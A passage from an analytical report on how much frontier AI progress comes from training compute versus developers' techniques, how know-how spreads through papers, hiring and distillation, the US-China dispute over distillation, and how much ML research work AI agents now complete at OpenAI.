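- νⱼ is the developer effect, which the researchers call "secret sauce": how much better developer j's models do than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period.
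- εᵢ is whatever remains, and belongs to the individual model.

The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%, or a score of 80% to about 90%.

This also gives a way to express technique as compute. A developer effect of 0.79 helps as much as a tenfold increase in compute, so it is worth ten times the compute. In general:

compute multiple = 10^(effect / β)

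DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 is equivalent to a small developer using 2.3 times as much compute, and Microsoft's effect of 1.41 is equivalent to using 60.5 times as much. The period effect for the last nine months of the data is 0.69, so shared progress was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute.

### The frontier and the levels below it

The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and they summarise compute's share at the frontier as 80–90%.

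They also looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 needed 10²³·¹ FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later needed only 10²¹·⁴, a 50-fold fall. When the researchers included small developers, the fall was almost 8,000-fold. The table divides both changes into their parts, in log-odds.

| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
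|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first comparison, the researchers estimate that compute grew about 5,000-fold, which accounts for more than the whole improvement. In the second, shared and private techniques contributed about equally to making up for the loss of compute.

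Unlike the changes in the table, the percentages for the frontier depend on the chosen starting point, so they are less reliable. The published coefficients reproduce both 77% and 88% if the starting point is a model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a millionth of what Llama 2 70B used. Starting at 10²² FLOP would give 52% and 81%.

Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, so the earlier percentages don't describe models in general either. Developer effects explained 14–18%, shared progress explained very little, and 47% was left over as differences between individual models. Even among models from the same major developer, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, after allowing for compute and release date. Specialisation, fine-tuning and errors in the compute figures may account for some of that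 spread.

The 7.5-fold gain equals about 3.4-fold a year, counting from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* opens with three similar estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. But nearly all of the gain came between the first period and the second, whose effect was already 0.70. The researchers found no further shared progress on this benchmark after mid-2024.

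Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found something similar with about 7,000 model versions and six benchmarks. They used older models to estimate the best score a developer could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute, then checked whether newer models stayed within that limit. The limit held well on four of the six benchmarks, but in mathematics it kept rising. Mertens and colleagues also found more shared progress in mathematics, equivalent to 11 times the compute.

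### Doubtful compute figures

GPT-4.5 has a large influence on the frontier result, but OpenAI never published its training compute. For closed models, the researchers used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. The site's author, Alan D. Thompson, lists benchmark performance among his grounds for estimating that xAI's Grok-3 has 3 trillion parameters, a figure xAI's chief executive later confirmed. If an estimate of compute comes partly from a model's test scores, using it to explain those scores is circular.

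The study's estimate for GPT-4.5, 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, also looks too high. It is eight times the figure for Grok 4, which Epoch AI describes as the largest known training run. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Even the largest cluster, running for the longest time at full theoretical speed, would have reached about a third of the study's figure.

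At a more realistic 15–35% of full speed, the run would have used about 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With β unchanged, compute would still be the largest factor, accounting for 1.4 to 2.2 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 would also look much more efficient than the −1.3 in the table suggests.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model of the last period, and compute accounted for 1.5 of the roughly 1.8 points by which it beat Llama 2. They took this as confirmation of their main result. But their figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion of its parameters. According to DeepSeek (2024), only 37 billion are active for each token, and the model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

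6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is one-eighteenth of the study's figure. With the correction, compute accounts for only about 0.5 of the 1.8 points, and technique for most of the rest. Correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change β, so this is only a rough check. Still, the correction reverses the result for the one top model whose developer published the necessary numbers, and it means the study understates how efficiently DeepSeek uses compute.

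The estimate of β was lower for larger models. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added 0.47 log-odds, compared with 1.10 among the smaller half. At the lower rate, compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, and shared progress would be equivalent to using about 50 times as much compute, instead of 7.5 times. Each half contains only 61 models, and overestimates of the compute used by the largest ones could have caused some of the difference.

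There is also a bias in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues found that some inventions help more at larger scale, so a regression may attribute part of their benefit to compute. Mertens and colleagues tested for this by letting β change over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What a developer effect contains

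Comparing Microsoft with DeepSeek is a good test of whether the developer effect measures skill. Taken literally, their figures mean that Microsoft uses compute about 26 times as efficiently as DeepSeek, which is hard to believe because DeepSeek is known for efficient training. The gap is partly due to the error in DeepSeek's compute figure. It also arises partly because the developer effect includes good data and help from stronger "teacher" models as well as engineering skill. For example, Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models, and the regression leaves out the compute OpenAI used to build its models.

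Minitron 4B, the end point of the 50-fold fall, has the same problem. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia took a finished model of 15.6 billion parameters, removed the parts that mattered least, and retrained the remainder to imitate the original. The study's 50-fold figure counts only the retraining, which used 94 billion tokens. Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, six times as much as training Flan-UL2.

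Nvidia's recipe takes this little compute only if the developer already has the larger model. A developer starting from nothing could not have used it to score 18% with a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study of progress across many tests, leaves out distilled models for this reason. Muralidharan and colleagues put the compute saving at 1.8-fold for a whole family of three models.

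Fine-tuning also complicates the comparison with small developers. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models derive from just 211 base models. If a hobbyist fine-tunes a Llama model, the result builds on Meta's training compute but may count as a small developer's work. Comparing Meta with small developers therefore partly means comparing Meta's own models with other people's versions of them.

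The regression leaves out compute used for experiments. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, but warned that this excluded earlier research and trial runs. If a developer spends heavily on experiments and finds a better recipe, the regression attributes the improvement to the developer's technique, even though much of the search relied on compute. A richer company could therefore buy some of the "secret sauce".

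### Reasoning models and other skills

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering questions. With those models included, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become dominant at the frontier.

That change could have a large effect. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. On the regression's scale, that is an effect of 0.79 from one family of methods, more than all the shared progress in the study. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. But the company was set to spend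 about $9 billion on research computing in 2025, nearly double the 2024 total, so it may have saved on the final run by spending more on experiments.

MMLU-Pro scores may also depend more on compute than scores on other tests do, since MMLU-Pro rewards broad knowledge. Coding seems to depend less on compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. The researchers repeated their analysis on a mathematics benchmark, where compute explained 75% of the top model's performance in the first period and 73% in the last. They did not test coding or long tasks for agents.

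### Why a small effect can hide an essential skill

The regression explains differences between models, so it can't measure the effect of a skill that every developer has. Even perfect data on compute would therefore not show that a developer doesn't need know-how.

If every company in the data knew methods that made training 100 times as efficient, the developer effects would be no larger than if none did, because the methods would improve every model equally. A newcomer without those methods would still need 100 times the compute to match them. Among leaders, as Epoch AI points out, a tenfold gap in compute between two developers stays tenfold when both gain equally from a method.

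The newcomer is also unlikely to appear in the data, because a team that gives up after a failed training run has no model to put on a leaderboard. The regression can therefore compare skilled developers only with less skilled ones who still managed to finish a model.

The regression also leaves out much of what know-how saves, because the formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, counts only the operations in one uninterrupted run. In Cottier's budget formula, an experienced team saves money by making fewer false starts and keeping its chips busier, but neither changes the number of parameters or tokens. OPT-175B would have the same training compute in the regression if its team had never had to restart the run.

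β therefore can't predict what would happen if a government or investor gave ten times as many chips to people who had never trained a large model. Nearly all the very large runs in the data came from companies that already had experienced teams. The regression shows how much such teams gained from more compute, and part of their skill lay in being able to use it.

### How much secret methods are worth

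Some people in the industry think unpublished methods matter more than chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that better algorithms were making training about three times as efficient every year, with further gains from improvements after pretraining. Leading developers had stopped publishing these advances. He thought that if American companies could also prevent leaks, they would be years ahead of China, an advantage that could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he guessed that export controls had only tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers.

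Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*, he said some secrets worth $100 million were only "a few lines of code". Such knowledge is secret but hardly tacit, since a spy could copy it in seconds. Amodei was asking for government help to protect these secrets, so he had a reason to stress their value.

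*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, also puts the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year. It warns that theft could save a rival years of work, and that a conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to reveal an idea.

The regression is too imprecise to show whether a leader's secrets are worth ten times the compute. OpenAI's developer effect is equivalent to about ten times the efficiency of a small developer, but its 95% range is 0.2 to about 550 times. The ranges for Anthropic and xAI are similarly wide.

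Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". It points out that open-weight models are not far behind, although their developers have less compute and worse data. This is good evidence against a large and lasting advantage in technique, but weaker evidence that the companies' methods were never valuable, because other developers may have copied them or relied on distillation.

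Aschenbrenner predicted that leading developers would pull further ahead of everyone else, and closed models further ahead of open-weight ones. That has not happened, as the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind in 2026. But he made an exception for leaks, which he considered the most likely way for China to stay competitive. The short lag therefore counts against his forecast that the secrets would be kept more than against his view of how valuable they are.

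Cloutier and colleagues expect rivals to work out every important advance eventually, so that only the delay is in doubt. If methods improve by a factor of r each year and followers get them d years late, then:

leader's advantage in efficiency = rᵈ

A six-month delay is equivalent to a 1.8-fold difference in compute at the 809-model study's rate of 3.4-fold a year, and a 3.2-fold difference at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year. Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 to 100 times would require a delay of about two to four years at the first rate, or one to two years at the second.

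## How know-how reaches other developers

Developers learn from one another by reading papers, reusing code, hiring people who have worked on a rival's ideas, and training on the answers of a rival's models. They also learn from a rival's success that an idea is worth trying. How long followers take to get a leader's methods depends on the route, and no route gives them everything the leader knows.

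### Papers and code

When Meta set out to copy GPT-3 in 2021, it could draw on more than OpenAI's paper. Other people had already published large collections of training text, smaller models with much the same design, and software for training big ones. Cottier used the term "diffusion cascade" for this process, in which a closed model becomes easier to build as the parts needed for it spread, even if its developer releases nothing more. He rated the parts from 1 to 5 by how much they had sped up the spread of models like GPT-3. Software tools got a 5, details accumulated across many papers got a 4, and small models and datasets each got a 3. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but four of the projects he studied, including Meta's, relied on the same software tool.

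In September 2019, Nvidia released Megatron-LM, a tool that handles tensor parallelism, the splitting of each layer across several chips, so engineers don't have to write that code from scratch. A graduate student at Brown University who had reproduced GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, said a high-school student could do the same with Megatron's code and enough money. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Nvidia's engineers seem to have spent time working out an equivalent, which they published in 2021, so other teams didn't have to repeat that work.

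Developers who used Megatron-LM still had a lot of work to do. Meta's engineers built on it, but a bug in their tensor parallelism code and repeated jumps in the loss still ruined some of their runs. Sid Black, the lead contributor to EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, told Cottier that Megatron-LM was very fast but frustrating to extend. Black estimated a 40–50% chance that his team had the skill to reproduce GPT-3 and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this was too high, because the team had never dealt with the unexpected problems of a run that large.

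A published method may not help the developers who copy it. Nathan Lambert, who toured China's main AI developers in spring 2026, told Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* that these companies test DeepSeek's inventions and sometimes find no improvement in their own models. A design that suits one company's chips, data and customers can be wrong for another.

Leading developers first delayed their papers, then stopped publishing them. Cottier estimates that OpenAI announced GPT-3 about seven months after training it and could have done so four months sooner. DeepMind waited 12 months to announce Gopher, and he thinks about nine of those months were avoidable. By 2024 outsiders had only rumours about the size of GPT-4. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser 2024), the podcast host Shawn Wang said that closed models were well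 ahead of open ones and that the gap was widening. When the interview appeared that August, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had just caught up with the original GPT-4.

Know-how kept spreading after frontier developers became more secretive, because followers publish too. Moonshot started from DeepSeek-V3's design when it built Kimi K2, and DeepSeek also invented the reinforcement-learning method GRPO. Leaders can read followers' papers too, so publication favours followers less than it did when OpenAI and Google were the ones publishing. Followers' papers also lack the leaders' most recent discoveries, which followers most want.

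### Knowing that an idea works

A developer can learn some things from a rival without any technical detail. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. Both companies already had the skills and the chips. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The GPT-3 paper was deliberately dull, and for about seven weeks few people searched for the model online. Interest rose sharply in July 2020, when people with early access began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working code.

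OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had a similar effect in September 2024. OpenAI published little about how it had trained o1 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users, but anyone could see that the approach worked. Within months, several developers had their own reasoning models. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after the announcement. If that is right, the most useful thing for other developers to learn was that the method worked. But the story is hearsay, and Anthropic may already have been experimenting with something similar.

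Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did it. His clearest example is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that it was far more accurate than earlier methods, but described its design only in outline. Within seven months a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. On the proteins in the field's main competition, AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2% on a common measure of accuracy and RoseTTAFold scored 80.3%. The outline helped the academics reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy without the details of its training procedure, which DeepMind published on the same day as their paper.

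A follower can also learn what to aim for from another follower. Zixuan Li, a director at Z.ai, explains in ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook* that his company focused on a public chatbot ranking in 2024. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, Z.ai decided that coding and agent tasks were more useful and made chat a lower priority. A rival's success narrows what a developer needs to try, but Z.ai still had to run many experiments, and both Z.ai and MiniMax continue to use far more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

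### People who change jobs

Engineers who change companies take with them much knowledge that isn't in any paper. According to Wang, news of what the leading developers were doing spread through San Francisco mainly because former classmates and colleagues talked at parties. California doesn't enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Employees still may not take trade secrets with them, and developers have gone to court over this. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files as he prepared to join OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, which denied the allegations. Courts can order people to return files, but they can do little to stop engineers from using what they have learned, such as what to look for when a training run goes wrong.

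Knowledge from an old job can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI not long before, but Wang's co-host, Alessio Fanelli, pointed out to Schneider and Hauser that Claude had reached the level of GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. Mistral's founders did better at first. Some had helped write Meta's paper on Llama, and their model beat Llama for its size. Fanelli also thought that a newcomer from OpenAI might have good ideas but be unable to use them, because large-scale training takes a cluster and specialists in algorithms, systems and hardware.

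Pay tends to draw people towards the companies with the most computing power. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year. At DeepSeek it is $100,000 to $200,000, or about half as much after allowing for the lower cost of living in China. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers leave leading companies for smaller ones, but many also move the opposite way, so it isn't clear that followers gain on balance.

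Meta provides the best test of what hiring can do, because it already had plenty of chips. Its Llama 3.1 had caught up with GPT-4 in July 2024, but the next generation, Llama 4, was a disappointment when it came out in April 2025. That summer Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, and offered researchers at OpenAI, Google and elsewhere very large sums to join. In April 2026 the division released Muse Spark, which was close to the frontier. Meta said it could now match a Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the training compute.

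The new staff probably account for some of the gain, but a year of general progress would have helped Meta anyway. If that progress was 3.4-fold, the yearly rate in the 809-model study, about a threefold gain would be due to Meta's own changes. If it was tenfold, as Epoch AI guesses, almost none of the gain would be. Meta also released Llama 4 less than three months after DeepSeek published R1, so it had little time to apply what R1's developers revealed about reasoning to that model.

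Meta's management changed as well. Lambert told Shao that many people blame Llama 4's failure on internal politics, with vice-presidents competing to show that their own contributions had raised the benchmark scores. A new chief with full authority might have fixed that without hiring anybody. Since Meta had built the best open-weight model only nine months earlier, a breakdown in the organisation seems at least as likely to have caused the failure as a lack of skill. The case shows that chips alone were not enough, but we can't tell from it how much know-how the recruits brought.

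DeepSeek took almost the opposite approach. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had studied and worked only in China. Yet in August 2026 DeepSeek's best model and Meta's both scored 155.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, though Meta owned far more computing power.

In Collins's study of the TEA laser, nobody built a working one without help from a laboratory that already had one. DeepSeek needed such help less because it could read more complete papers, download and inspect other developers' models, and query the leading developers' products. Those developers say it also trained on the answers.

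### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, a "teacher" model gives a probability for every token that might come next in a text, and a "student" learns to give the same probabilities. For each position in the text, the training algorithm tries to reduce

−Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If the teacher thinks "large" has a 60% chance and "big" a 30% chance, the student learns that both are good choices and that "large" is the better one.

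A customer of a closed model usually sees only the token that the model chose. The follower can still collect millions of answers and train its own model to reproduce them, as it would with demonstrations written by people. Training then minimizes −log q, where q is the probability that the follower's model assigns to the token that appeared. Each token conveys less information than the closed model's full set of probabilities would, but the method works, and most people now call it distillation too.

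When DeepSeek released R1, it also published a demonstration in which it trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples total about 4 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers.

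| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to its teacher, although R1 has about 20 times as many parameters in total. The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on MATH but little of it on the harder AIME problems, and on GPQA it scored not much above the 25% expected from guessing. Because students lose more on some skills than on others, estimates of how much compute distillation saves depend on the test. Epoch AI found a severalfold saving in pretraining compute on GPQA and a saving of a hundredfold or more on MATH.

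Broader evidence points to a smaller saving. Olmo 3, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5 mini's only 56% of the time. The small models do much worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

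### What American developers say their rivals took

Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reports that OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic gave figures for three Chinese companies that it said had trained on Claude's answers in breach of its terms. The table lists those figures with each company's lag at the release of its best model up to mid-August 2026.

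| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills they targeted | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 6 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, vision | 4 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | 10 |

If each exchange ran to about 10,000 tokens, MiniMax collected more than 100 billion tokens, at least 25 times what DeepSeek used to train its four student models. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

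Yet MiniMax was the furthest behind of the three, which suggests that the amount a company copies is a poor guide to how good its model will be. The comparison doesn't show that distillation does harm, because the numbers come from a single teacher and cover different periods, and MiniMax had less money than its rivals for the rest of the work.

The totals grew during the year. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic said in September that it had traced more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. It said that Alibaba had also used Claude to help with AI research, including reinforcement learning and model design. A follower that does this can get both training data and advice on how to train a model from the same product.

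DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer requests for comment on the February figures, according to iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says*. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. In response, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, as The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

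Moonshot and the White House could both be partly right about K3. K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5 went on public sale. Pretraining a model as large as K3 takes longer than that, so Fable 5 could have shaped only the last stages of its training. Moonshot may have used earlier Claude models before then.

Anthropic has an interest in the argument, since it sells the model that others copied and has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China. It argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and that people who see Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions have failed overlook how much of it came from American models. On September 8 the FBI and two other American security agencies supported the factual part of the claim, naming six Chinese companies, including the three in the table, that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. The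 number of exchanges measures how hard a company tried, but neither Anthropic nor the agencies have shown how much better the resulting models became.

### How much it helps

How much a developer gains from a stronger model's outputs depends on the stage of training. In *Open models recap*, a conversation with the researcher Florian Brand, Lambert says that worked solutions from a stronger model are ideal for supervised fine-tuning. He thinks a million good examples might have taken a follower close to the frontier a few years ago. Developers now get most of their progress from reinforcement learning, where he thinks another developer's model helps much less.

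The technology writer Ben Thompson argues instead that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because a follower can use the leader's model to grade its own model's attempts. Anthropic did find DeepSeek using Claude as a grader. But Lambert replies that a large run includes tens of millions of attempts, and that using the strongest models to grade them all would be very slow and expensive. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have covered less than 1% of a run with 20 million attempts. DeepSeek could have used them to train its own grader, in which case a weaker version of Thompson's argument would hold.

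In distillation, the strongest teacher model doesn't reliably produce the strongest student. One of the best public datasets of worked reasoning comes from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model. Lambert says many researchers have tried to improve on it with answers from newer and much better models, and have failed without knowing why. He thinks Chinese developers have found unpublished ways to make this work. If so, distillation itself depends on tacit or secret knowledge.

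Lambert and Brand also point out that anyone could train on the answers of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. If distillation were enough to build such a model, many companies would have caught up with Moonshot and Z.ai, and few have. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, likewise attributes much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. She compares heavy distillation to a school that teaches pupils to pass tests. Her comparison fits the larger lags that evaluators find on private benchmarks than on public ones, though tuning to the public benchmarks could produce the same pattern.

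### The policy response

American officials have mostly issued warnings. On April 23, 2026, Kratsios sent a memo accusing companies based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to The Next Web, he told government departments to share intelligence with American developers and help them strengthen their defences, but the memo imposed no penalties. The day before, a House committee had approved a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them.

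In June, export controls still didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026). In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS called for the American government to link the issue to chip exports. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, came closer to this in July, when he threatened to put offenders on the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. China promised to retaliate.

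The developers' own defences may have had more effect. In November Reuters reported that Z.ai had missed the planned release date of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has slowed down for the same reason. As it became harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the company turned to Google's and Meta's, according to a Chinese-language summary of the same report, etnet's *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施* (2026). Meta's recovery gave Moonshot another source of training data. One developer's safeguards therefore stop frontier capabilities from spreading only if every other developer with a comparable model has safeguards too.

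### Stolen weights

A thief who copied a leader's weights would immediately have its current model. But in the interview with Schneider and Hauser, Wang said the thief would also need the matching code, and might or might not be able to reconstruct it. Building the next model would take much more, including experience of running very large clusters, some of it specific to one company's data centre. Fanelli compared this to the Soviet Union's copying of Western computer chips. The Soviets could copy a chip but not the process that produced it, so they soon fell behind again.

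Stolen weights would still help with training. A thief could use the stolen model to teach a new one, with access to its full output probabilities that the developer couldn't cut off. The thief could also train the stolen model further. In 2022, Cottier knew of no language model that had been stolen, and neither did two security specialists he asked. But a successful thief might leave no trace, and models have become far more valuable since then.

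### Whether followers can make up for a tenfold gap

Ho asked in April 2026 whether all this could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and concluded that it probably couldn't. Better ideas are as likely to come from the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay staff more, and leaders can copy followers too. He also cites an economic estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2–3%. That isn't directly comparable, but it gives little reason to think that learning from others can replace 90% of a budget. Of the legal routes, he thinks only distillation clearly helps followers more than leaders, and he guesses that it offers a severalfold saving, which is less than the tenfold saving they would need.

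The earlier formula for a smaller-budget follower's lag can turn Ho's guess into a prediction. If distillation has the same effect as quadrupling the follower's budget, it reduces a tenfold gap to 2.5-fold. Assuming the follower's budget grows as fast as the leader's, distillation then cuts the lag from seven months to three if software improves tenfold a year, or from 12 months to five if it improves only twofold. Kimi K3, which came out three months after Ho wrote, was four months behind on Epoch AI's index, within this range. This is a weak test because estimates of software progress may already include some of the gains from distillation.

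Ho's main claim was that developers with so much less compute would not fully catch up, and the models released by August support this. K3, the best Chinese model on the index, scored five points less than Fable 5. Raschka's figure of 93 days for K3.1 Pro in December suggests that Moonshot had come closer by then, but it was still behind.

Moonshot may have had more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, though. Lambert believes the Chinese developers had much more computing power for this generation of models than for the one before, through rented and smuggled chips as well as Chinese ones. They also have far fewer customers, which leaves more of their chips free for research. If Moonshot's real disadvantage in research was fourfold or fivefold, the other routes had less to make up for than Ho assumed. A Moonshot engineer's simpler explanation to Lambert was that trying to catch up takes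 fewer resources than trying to advance the frontier.

The safeguards of late 2026 should have provided a cleaner test, since a follower that depends on distillation ought to fall behind when it loses access to the models it distills from. Z.ai's delay fits that prediction. But the American rule on rented chips took effect in November, before anyone could see how far the safeguards alone would set followers back, and the rule may now delay Z.ai's release into 2027. Z.ai has also partly worked around both problems. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, an improved version of a 750-billion-parameter model, and it says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times the size.

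A person familiar with Moonshot's operations expects the company to release its next flagship model, Kimi K4, around mid-2027. If K4 is no further behind the frontier than K3 was, despite months of poorer access to chips and teacher models, Ho probably underestimated how much followers can work out for themselves.

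## How much machine-learning engineering AI now does

Engineers trying to match a leading developer's model can now hand part of the work to AI agents, and so can that developer's own staff. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The report is subtitled "The jagged frontier" because the agents are much better at some kinds of work than at others.

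### What the agents finish at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title as the November one, described how the company made such estimates. An AI classifier judged whether an agent had done what a researcher asked, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which makes agents look better than they are if they do worst on work that is hard to judge. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so some of these details may have changed.

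OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to delegate to agents. They may delegate harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress, or learn not to delegate tasks that agents get wrong, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI warns that changes in the mix of tasks could account for part of the rise.

The table shows success rates for different kinds of work. Some of the figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), both of which cover the same report. The rows include both broad categories and narrower tasks, so they may overlap.

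| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communicating findings and decisions | 69% |
| Analysis, such as reading experimental results | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

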